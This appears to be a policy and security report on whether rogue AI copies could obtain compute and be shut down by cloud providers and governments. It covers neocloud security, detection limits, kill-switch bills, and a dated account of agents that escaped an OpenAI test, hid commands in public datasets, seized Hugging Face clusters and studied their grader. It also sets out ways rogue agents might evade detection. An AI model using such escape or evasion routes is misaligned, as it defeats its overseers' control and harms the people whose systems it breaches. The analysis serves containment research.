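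For small models, the number of chips matters more than their combined speed, because a copy of a model like Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip. CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips, each equivalent to 1.6 H100s on average. If the other owners have a similar mix, the compute outside the largest owners amounts to about 3.5 million chips, most of which could run at least one copy.

The outside share fell over this period, but the amount of outside compute grew. If the world's total tripled in 2025, it was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Even if 37% of that was outside the hyperscalers, as in early 2024, outside compute came to about 2.5 million. A year later it was 5.8 million. In the two-sector model, R depends on the outside share rather than the amount, but more machines let a population of copies grow larger before it runs out of hosts.

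### Most of it is already busy

A rogue AI trying to rent compute has to compete with companies that rented it earlier. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts and keeps the same chips for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two large data centres, to Anthropic. By May 2026 supply was tight, and the hourly price of renting an accelerator had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

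The market changes quickly, though. In March 2025 the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis called it a buyers' market, with accelerators widely available from more than 100 neoclouds and hyperscalers. Even during a shortage, when renting is more expensive, someone who needs one server for a week can often still find one, and a copy of a small model needs less than that.

Scarcity is less of an obstacle to a copy that breaks in. Companies often leave rented accelerators idle part of the time, as SemiAnalysis staff saw when a neocloud's monitoring system accidentally showed them other customers' usage. An intruder could use those idle hours without outbidding anyone, although a customer who monitors usage would see the change.

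### Chinese owners

Most chips that belong to Chinese companies are probably in China, where American authorities can't order anyone to shut them down. Epoch AI counts 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips bought through official channels since 2022, and adds Huawei's AI chips, nearly all of which it assumes stay in China. It doesn't identify which companies own the chips. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which US export rules allowed in early 2026, so some of the chips they use belong to companies under the jurisdiction of American courts.

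Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. They would hold between 1,900 and 10,000 copies of a very large model, and they may outnumber the chips China bought officially. Nvidia sold these chips to someone, so the 5.8 million already includes them, and the estimate changes only who has them. Epoch AI thinks most went through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

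Smuggled accelerators are about the worst kind of compute outside the hyperscalers for containment, because their owners broke the law to get them, or bought them from someone who did, and have little reason to report an intrusion or allow inspections. Chinese authorities could still act against a copy of a rogue AI running in China, and they might want to as much as anyone else. How much they would help other governments is a political question that can't be answered from ownership figures.

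### Gaming cards and rental marketplaces

According to Epoch AI, the ownership data cover data-centre chips from Nvidia and AMD and chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not the graphics cards in gaming computers. Leaving those cards out hardly affects the estimate for very large models, because a 10 TB model would need more than 400 RTX 4090s, each with 24 GB of memory, and the RTX 4090 was one of the best gaming cards of its generation. It matters a great deal for small models, since a compressed model with 27 billion weights can fit on a single card.

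People are also getting better at linking ordinary computers together. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) describes how the startup Exo connected an Nvidia desktop AI computer to an Apple Mac Studio and ran a model faster than the Nvidia machine could alone. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this because a few providers now host nearly all the most powerful systems and have a lot of control over them. He thought home-built clusters would give people some control back. Such clusters would also reduce the providers' control over rogue copies.

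Some owners of private accelerators rent them to strangers through marketplaces such as Vast.ai, which the forum thread *Vast.ai* advertised as three to five times cheaper for training models. A marketplace is easier to police than scattered hardware because one company handles the accounts and payments. Vast.ai told forum users that it was an American corporation and took card payments through Stripe. It could therefore close a suspicious account and stop the machines rented through it, wherever they were. An owner who lets a copy of a rogue AI run on a home computer without using a marketplace leaves no account or payment record.

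### Could anyone deny rogue copies their compute?

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that AI systems able to copy themselves and adapt could bring the world to a point of no return. He thought that even restarting every machine at the large cloud providers would not eliminate them, because someone could download the model and start it again, or copies could lie dormant on private computers.

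A critic replied under the post that such systems would have to operate at the edges of society while people tried to find them and shut them down, and that the more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. The critic agreed that stopping them from stealing money would be hard, but thought that stopping them from spending it on compute would be fairly easy, because any system that spent millions of dollars would look like a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to catch.

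Wijk, in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, disagreed about how easy it would be. Wijk works on threat models at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. He pointed out that the world had many untracked accelerators, both gaming cards and data-centre chips, and that he could buy or rent them from many sellers with hardly any identity checks. AI agents with money could pay people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or set up fake AI startups. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep its rules loose to attract business.

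Wijk also thought the agents could find data centres that rent space and ask few questions, or put their own machines in ordinary office buildings. If they worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security habits, the police might catch some without finding the others. He compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have rarely eliminated completely. Another participant said they had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check.

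The two sides were closer than they sounded. Wijk claimed only that shutting down every rogue AI might be very hard, even with a determined effort. He thought the world could deny them most of the supply of accelerators, more so as time went on. He didn't claim that they could get 5% of all accelerators, or that they could take over or do major damage without much greater abilities or resources. The critic said that the chance of anyone noticing them depended heavily on scale, and thought that a few surviving copies would be a small problem compared with the benefits of AI, but didn't argue that the authorities would find them all.

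Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the size of each copy. At the rates given earlier, renting hardware for a hundred copies of the 10 TB model would cost roughly $1 million to $1.5 million a day. The bill would reach the critic's "millions" within two or three days, and a fake startup spending that much would attract attention from banks as well as the cloud company. A hundred copies of Qwen3.6-27B would cost between $2,400 and $4,800 a day, about as much as a small software company might spend.

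Large models also need enough electricity to make them hard to hide. CoreWeave's H100s draw about 1.5 kW each, including their share of the servers around them, so one copy of a very large model needs about 235 kW, as much as 185 average American homes. An office building might be able to supply that, but the landlord would want to know what it was for. A single accelerator uses about as much as a space heater. Wijk's hidden office data centre is therefore easy to believe for small models and much harder to believe for the largest. His own case is closer to the largest models, since he had in mind future AIs of roughly human ability, and participants in the thread assumed weights of 5 to 10 TB.

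Neither side expected rogue copies to compete with the large AI companies for compute. This is a reason to think that concentration limits how much harm the copies can do, even if it doesn't eliminate them. The argument is weaker if the copies aim to commit theft or sabotage, for which a few hundred accelerators may be enough.

### How secure are the neoclouds?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned in September 2026 that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, according to MindStudio. He wrote that the next AI agents to go rogue will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their defences substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

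There is good evidence for the first half of that warning. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests by SemiAnalysis of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July. At some providers, testers could see information about other customers on the same hardware or read those customers' data. At one, a chain of flaws would have let one customer run programs on another's machines, though the testers demonstrated this only between two accounts of their own. The exposed customers included banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency.

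These were mostly old, publicly known flaws in software that the providers hadn't updated, or mistakes in setting it up, so an AI agent doesn't need to discover anything new to exploit them. However, an average neocloud has much less compute than a hyperscaler. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. Those 15 would hold fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average, enough to run about 350 copies of a very large model or tens of thousands of copies of a small one.

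Within 90 days, every neocloud had either confirmed in writing that it had fixed the problem or let the testers check. One neocloud's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a published finding, saying that its engineers had since fixed the flaw, and SemiAnalysis refused. Together, a neocloud that also sells access to AI models, is the only one the testers know of that pays outsiders to report flaws. The others offer at most a contact address.

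Being large doesn't guarantee good security. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed four checks that a low-rated neocloud failed completely, but Azure ran an outdated Nvidia driver in two of the environments SemiAnalysis tested. Microsoft and Google pay researchers six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, which suggests a more systematic approach to security. SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies and promotes its own rating system, so it has some incentive to report dramatic findings, although it told the providers how to reproduce each one.

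The second half of Sutskever's warning is a prediction. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator control of several server clusters, which showed that agents can take over the software that manages a company's machines. But OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to a test. Whether a future system would do the same to get more compute for itself depends on its goals, or on those of whoever releases it.

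### Would consolidation shrink the outside share?

Many people in the industry doubt that so many neoclouds can survive. SemiAnalysis distinguishes four giants (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius) from a couple of dozen newcomers with little capacity or experience of running data centres. According to Briefly's *Rent-a-GPU neoclouds need to adapt or die*, the consultancy McKinsey considers the whole business fragile because companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips compete mostly on price.

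The effect of consolidation on the 29% share outside the hyperscalers depends on who buys the machines. Mergers between neoclouds would leave that share unchanged. They would still help somewhat, because fewer companies would have to cooperate in a purge and a larger neocloud can afford a proper security team. However, a merged company might keep its weakest member's old software, at least for a while.

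The outside share would fall if hyperscalers bought the neoclouds. Buying CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, would raise the hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 75%. In the two-sector model, the spread is contained at 79%. To go from 71% to 79%, hyperscalers would have to buy 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what CoreWeave owns. Competition authorities might well object before the purchases reached that total.

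If a neocloud went bankrupt, its creditors would probably sell its accelerators to the highest bidders. Some of the hardware would end up with small companies, universities or private buyers that aren't counted in any statistics. The share of compute outside the largest owners would stay the same, but the hardware would be harder to find.

Several companies and governments are also working against concentration. Nvidia invests directly in neoclouds so that a few hyperscalers don't dominate its sales. Governments fund national AI projects to avoid depending on American cloud companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want to own more of the compute they use. Rising prices in 2026 also help weak neoclouds survive longer. Consolidation would probably reduce the number of owners outside the five largest much faster than it reduced their share of the compute, and it would not affect gaming cards.

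## What can a provider see and switch off, and who can order it to act?

A cloud provider knows who pays for each machine, what hardware it uses and which addresses it exchanges data with, and staff can stop the machine in minutes. They usually can't see what the machine is working on, and a copy of a rogue AI running on a stolen account looks like an established customer. In July 2026 OpenAI needed about 12 days to stop agents that had escaped from a test, although it controlled the computers their models ran on. Cloud contracts generally let a provider close a suspicious account. Proposals to let the American or British government order a shutdown had not become law by late November 2026, and the main American one probably wouldn't apply to a company that only rents out hardware.

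### Opening an account

When a rogue AI signs up to rent a machine, the provider gets a name, an email address, usually a phone number, the customer's internet address, and a card or bank account. These details show that somebody can pay, but not who controls the account. A rogue AI could use a stolen card, pay a person to open the account, or act through a company it had set up. The provider often learns about a stolen card when its owner disputes the charge, which can take weeks. If a front company pays from its own bank account, there is no cardholder to dispute the charge. Stricter checks would help most at providers that now ask for little more than a working card.

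In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. It would have been poorly suited to catching a rogue AI. The rule was meant to expose foreign hackers, so a copy of the AI posing as an American business would have faced less scrutiny. A copy that only ran a finished model would have done no training for the provider to report.

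Checking users' identities is hard even for a company with a strong reason to do it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month. A company can withdraw a model from all its users even when it can't check who they are, and doing so would stop every instruction-only copy that depended on the model.

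Hyperscalers usually don't let new customers rent powerful accelerators straight away. They limit what each account can use, often to none of the best chips, and the customer has to ask for more and explain why. An AI that writes well could probably give a convincing explanation, so the limits would mainly delay it. If every provider did this, and approval added five days to the five that a copy already takes to start another, *b* would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and R would halve.

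A stolen account avoids all these checks. Its real owner passed them long ago, has a record of paying on time, and may already have permission to rent many accelerators.

### Watching a running machine

Once the machine is running, the provider's records show its type and location, when it started, how much data it sends and receives, and which addresses it communicates with. The provider can also measure how much electricity the hardware uses. These records look much the same for a rogue copy as for an ordinary AI company. If the agent program and the model share a machine, most of their activity never crosses the network.

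Encryption hides much of what customers do from the provider. The provider can see that a machine contacted a website, but not what it sent there. Customers can encrypt their disks with their own keys, and some recent accelerators can keep data encrypted while working on it, so that the provider's staff can't read it. Banks and hospitals want this protection. On ordinary machines, a provider could often inspect the memory because it controls the underlying software. But customers expect it not to, and many would leave if it searched every machine for rogue AI.

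An attacker can also hide traffic by sending it through a trusted website. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August on the July attack, its agents kept control of Hugging Face's machines by putting commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, which a script on each machine checked every five seconds. The agents also encrypted a stolen 16 MB file, split it into five parts and uploaded them to another public dataset. A network log would mostly have shown Hugging Face's machines exchanging data with Hugging Face.

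Copies of a rogue AI that break into servers are easier to notice than copies that rent them, because they have to search for targets instead of filling in sign-up forms. In June, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm when agents probed large numbers of connection points inside the company's research network.

The victim of a stolen account may notice before the provider does, if the bill is large enough. At the rents given earlier, a copy on one A100 adds between $720 and $1,440 to a monthly bill. A household would notice that, but a company that spends $100,000 a month on cloud services might not. A copy of the 10 TB model would add so much more that most companies would notice within days, or sooner if they had set a spending alert.

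An intruder in a company's cloud account is harder to recognise when the company runs its own AI agents. Jack Miller of HelmGuard writes in *Cyber security* that when the company began monitoring its agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task. A company that doesn't monitor its agents might mistake an intruder's activity for theirs.

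### Complaints, suspensions and warnings

The victim of an attack can send the provider an abuse report with the attacker's internet address and the time, and the provider can look up which account was using that address. This works well if the attack comes directly from the machine running the copy. But OpenAI's agents sent some of their attacks through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the company's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). A report to Modal would have identified the customer rather than the agents. Modal could have closed the application, but the agents' models were running elsewhere, and the agents could have looked for another route.

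After a provider decides to act, it can stop the machine, block the payment method and refuse new accounts that use the same details. It should keep the disk, because the files may show where else the copy has been. But the disk probably also holds the weights, so staff have to restrict access to it.

Other providers can then look for the same payment details, addresses, stolen passwords or files. A file's digital fingerprint is easy to share and check, but changing a single model weight gives the file a new one. Privacy law limits what a company may reveal about its customers. A provider that has closed one suspicious account may not realise that other providers need to know.

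### The Hugging Face break-in by date

The July break-in is the best-documented case so far of how quickly companies notice out-of-control agents. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, one of them an unreleased research model, could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way out and looked for the answers to their test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report, but the date when Hugging Face cut off access comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by Dubach.

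| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs leave messages for one another on an internal software server. By 26 May, agents have used it to reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of this. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server. The probing alarm sounds the next day, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
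| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI takes it offline, fixes some flaws and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
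| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the research model's family, and then stops all training and use of the model itself. |
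| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family still running and shuts it down. |

Hugging Face detected the intruding agents within about two days of their reaching its live systems, but they had needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands in one place to administrator control of several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the agents did much of this over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

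Its investigators also tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The team instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Providers that expect to investigate a rogue AI may need a capable model of their own ready beforehand.

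Hugging Face had records of the attack but didn't know which model or company was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents but didn't know what they had done to Hugging Face. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had published its disclosure, the two companies found that they both had records of the same stolen credentials, the same account at another company and one of OpenAI's server names.

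### What OpenAI's control made easier

The agents' models ran throughout on computers that OpenAI controlled. The scripts the agents left at Hugging Face contained no model, so they were not copies in the sense used here, and they could do little once the agents stopped sending commands. Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its systems, but only OpenAI could stop the models. If a rogue AI had moved its weights to someone else's machines, OpenAI would have been in Hugging Face's position, trying to trace an attacker it couldn't switch off.

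Unlike a cloud provider, OpenAI could also read everything on its own machines without breaching a customer's privacy, and it didn't need a court's permission to stop anything. It still took about 12 days to contain the agents after they first got internet access in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In June its monitoring raised an alarm, and the staff who saw it linked it to the right test but let the test continue.

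A cloud provider might have reacted sooner, if only because it would not have been expecting hacking. OpenAI's staff were running hacking tests, whereas an accountancy firm would have no good reason to probe a network from a rented machine. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products, which were switched off for these tests, would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. This is some reason to think that instruction-only copies could be stopped, because their calls could go through the same safeguards.

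The two-sector model's R of 1.30 is based on the assumption that the hyperscalers take one day on average to remove a copy. If they took two days, as Hugging Face did, R would be 1.44. If they took 12 days, as OpenAI did, R would be 2.86, which is as bad as if most copies had learned to avoid the hyperscalers altogether. One incident can't establish an average, and neither company is a hyperscaler, but the incident suggests that one day is optimistic for an owner who isn't looking for a rogue AI.

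OpenAI's clean-up was also incomplete at first, even though the company had full control. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator control. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July had survived for six days after the company thought it had shut down the whole family. A provider could also leave keys behind or miss a version during a clean-up.

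The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to survive, which limits what we can infer from their behavior. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who examined the incident, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the agents kept working together after they had the answers and began studying the system that would score them. The researchers had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

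### A copy that pays its bills and breaks no law

Suppose that an escaped model runs an honest business, pays for its machines on time and harms nobody. People debating this case online disagree about whether Amazon would act if someone reported such a customer on AWS, its cloud service. Some expect AWS staff to act quickly against a customer who doesn't pay, but to take much less notice of a claim that a paying customer is an escaped AI. They also doubt that it's illegal for an AI to rent a server. On one reading of American company law, a limited liability company can operate without a human owner or manager, and an AI could sign the rental contract through one.

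Others in the debate think AWS could easily close the account. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer at once for endangering other people or the provider's systems, and end the contract for any reason after a notice period. Amazon would also get terrible publicity if people knew it was hosting an AI that might be plotting against them. Payment companies could add to the pressure. App stores and websites have removed lawful sexual content because payment firms didn't want to be associated with it, so Visa or Mastercard might persuade a provider to close the account even if the AI itself didn't alarm the provider. This wouldn't work on a provider that accepts cryptocurrency.

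The law helps more if somebody stole the weights. The developer could ask a court to stop the use of its property, and could give the provider good evidence of what the customer was running. Some participants suggested that copyright holders might get the servers seized by suing over the model's training data, though a judge would probably want more than a suspicion. With an open-weight model, the developer has usually given everyone permission to run it, so it has no claim. American security agencies would probably step in if they saw a threat to national security, but they would have little reason to look for a copy that behaved well.

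AWS probably has the authority to close the account, but it may not act quickly enough. If each copy starts another every five days on average and none are removed, one copy becomes about 16 in two weeks and about 400 in 30 days. A provider that waited for a court hearing or gave a month's notice would therefore have many more copies to deal with, unless it could suspend the account in the meantime.

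Someone also has to know which customer to report. An honest copy attracts no complaints, disputed payments or hacking alerts. While it stays honest it does little damage, but it can save money and start more copies that may later behave differently. Participants in the debate recognised that a copy relying on one provider could lose everything in a single suspension, and they expected a dangerous copy to keep backups on home computers or with human helpers.

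### American bills aimed at AI companies

Colgan and colleagues found that American officials couldn't quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system. Several proposals from 2026 would give governments other powers, but most target the companies that build AI, not those that own the computers.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Does it reach the host of a stolen or open model? | Status in late November 2026 |
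|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Companies that sell access to very expensive models | Probably not | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | AI developers | Probably not | Introduced in July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Organisations that use AI agents, by following guidelines | Only through advice | Announced in September |
| Shutdown amendments (UK) | Data centres, in the House of Commons version | Yes | The government refused to support them |
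| Government's AI clause (UK) | AI companies, including foreign ones | It gives no power to shut anything down | In the bill that MPs debated on 24 November |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

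Such a company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off individual users and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

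The bill's definition of losing control includes a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, so it is meant to cover something like an escape. But the order would go to the company that sells the system. If the weights were stolen, that company could shut down its own service while the stolen copy kept running elsewhere. A neocloud that rented a server to the copy would probably not count as the seller, because it would earn money from hardware rather than from selling the model.

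A hyperscaler might qualify because it sells access to an expensive model. Even then, the bill refers to the company's own technology, which probably doesn't include whatever a customer has loaded onto a rented machine. A small open model like Qwen3.6-27B very probably cost far less than $100 million to train, so the bill wouldn't cover copies of it. The bill requires the department to update the definitions every year. The Secretary could widen them, and would have to consider how companies release their weights when doing so.

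Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill may not cover the July break-in, although Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind the incident. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could answer that the attack on Hugging Face was no longer part of any test, and that the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. A court might have to decide whether the bill applies. The agents had also finished attacking Hugging Face before anyone knew whom to order to act.

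Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, similarly told Reason magazine, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also feared that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is strong for a copy on someone else's computers, because an order to the developer wouldn't reach it however quickly it was issued, but weaker for instruction-only copies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said that no existing law guarantees that AI companies can shut their systems down.

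The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. By then he will be fourth in the House Democratic leadership, which should improve the bill's chances.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could prevent an escape but wouldn't help find a copy afterwards. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, to write guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them. That bill deals more directly with the hardest part of the case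 of the honest copy, which is working out what the customer is, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to switch an agent off.

### Britain's argument over switching off data centres

A British proposal would have applied more directly to the companies that own the machines. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the support of 11 MPs. It would have allowed ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre", in an emergency, according to the copy in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that backed it. The power would not have depended on who built the model, so it could have covered stolen and open models.

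Data centres would also have had to install equipment for carrying out such an order and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They would have had as much notice as possible and could have challenged the order in the High Court. The government didn't endorse the plan. Kelly's (2026) *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that members of the House of Lords made another attempt in September. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, sponsored it.

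The government rejected that one too. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. It is right that one country can do little alone. If Britain had 3% of the hosts and instantly removed every copy there, R would fall by only about 3%, assuming that copies lasted equally long everywhere. But this is a weak argument against having the power, because every country could say the same, and a simultaneous purge needs each country's providers to take part. TechRadar's contributor makes a more practical objection, that a business runs thousands of connected AI services and stopping them all to deal with one would do more harm than the incident. Sobel's text did allow ministers to stop a single AI system, but somebody would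 still have had to identify it.

Any power with the same scope as the rest of the bill would also have missed many hosts. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill's new security duties apply to data centres with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if a company uses the centre only for its own needs. At the 1.5 kW per H100 used earlier, a site just under the lower limit could run about four copies of the very large model or more than 600 copies of a small one. A company's own centre could be ten times as large and still be exempt.

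The government chose to collect information instead. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), it announced on 12 October that its cybersecurity centre and AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents with autonomous agents. A week later it proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

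MPs debated the bill on 24 November. Miller, who wants it to go further, writes that the clause covers incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and that the minister couldn't immediately give an example. HelmGuard's agent that tried to fetch secrets caused no incident, so the company would have had no duty to report it. A copy running quietly on a rented server might cause no incident either, and the government would learn about it only if the provider did.

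## When could a large provider help copies spread?

A large provider helps a rogue AI spread when copies of the AI can make better use of the provider's systems than its staff can. Copies might exploit a flaw in software that many providers share, or take over the tools a provider uses to manage its machines. They might also gain time because a provider hesitates to switch off services that millions of people depend on. Incidents since 2023 are evidence of all three weaknesses, though none of those described here involved a rogue AI or gave an intruder control of a hyperscaler's accelerators. In the two-sector model, the same machines would be safer with small owners only if copies lasted more than 20 days on average at the hyperscalers.

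### One flaw, many providers

Companies that rent accelerators often run their software in containers, which keep programs apart on the same machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects the containers to the accelerators. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, that let a container take full control of the machine underneath. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, AI services at all the major cloud providers relied on the toolkit. The danger was greatest where several customers shared a machine, because one of them could use the flaw to reach the others' data and models. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025).

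A flaw like this lets a copy spread from one customer to another, which the provider normally prevents. In the two-sector model, a copy at a hyperscaler lasts a day, so the population there can grow on its own if each copy starts more than one other a day this way. If each starts two a day, the population would grow about sevenfold in two days. Palisade's agents made a copy in an hour or less, so two a day would not be difficult if there were enough vulnerable machines within reach.

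Wiz told Nvidia about the flaw on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. Amazon followed two days later with its *Amazon Linux 2023 Security Advisory* (2025). On 18 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to the flaw's entry in MITRE's catalogue. Defenders acted quickly once they had a fix, but an attacker who had found the same flaw in May would have had two months to use it. Fixes can also fail. *AWS EKS Security Best Practices* cites a finding by the security company Trend Micro that Nvidia's September 2024 fix for a similar flaw in the toolkit was incomplete.

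Wiz advises providers to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer. A copy that broke out of its container would then control only a machine that its own customer was already renting.

This danger also depends little on how many companies own the chips. Neoclouds use Nvidia's software too, so dividing a hyperscaler's accelerators among fifty small companies would leave the flaw in place and require fifty teams to fix it. Some of them would probably be slow, since SemiAnalysis found old, publicly known flaws at neoclouds in 2026.

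Not all AI compute runs on Nvidia chips. *Concentrated Compute as a Cybersecurity Risk*, a page on the reference site Longterm Wiki, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at 90–95% and compares this to a farm that grows a single crop. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply a lower share of the installed hardware. About 40% of Nvidia's compute is outside the hyperscalers, but only 29% of all AI compute is, so Nvidia's chips can make up at most 0.29/0.4, or about 73%, of the total. A flaw in Nvidia's toolkit wouldn't affect Google's TPUs or Amazon's own chips, although Longterm Wiki notes that different chips may still share other software, such as Linux.

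### Who controls the switch

A provider uses a central system, often called the control plane, to start and stop its machines and control who may use them. An intruder with enough access to this system could start copies on idle hardware and cancel commands to shut them down.

The best-documented breach to reach many customers of a large cloud provider gave the hackers access to email, which would not by itself let copies spread. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers had a signing key that Microsoft made in 2016, which let them issue themselves valid logins. Because of another flaw, the key gave access to essentially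 any account worldwide in Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff noticed it on 15 June because they had written their own alarm using activity records that came only with a more expensive subscription. After the department's call, Microsoft took ten days to discover that the hackers were using one of its own keys, and nine months later it still didn't know how they had got it. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

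The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigated major incidents for the US government, called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the case is stronger evidence about Microsoft than about hyperscalers in general. The key gave access to mailboxes, not accelerators, but the breach is still a reason to doubt that a hyperscaler would remove copies within a day if the copies held its credentials.

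A flaw reported in July 2025 came closer to the control plane. It was in Entra ID, the Microsoft system that decides who may log in to an organisation's accounts. Mollema (2025), the researcher who reported it, wrote in *One Token to rule them all* that it could have given him complete access to almost every organisation that uses the system, except probably those in separate national clouds. Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of his report, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Harris (2025), in *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, found no indication that anyone had exploited it. This outcome depended on an honest researcher finding the flaw before an attacker did.

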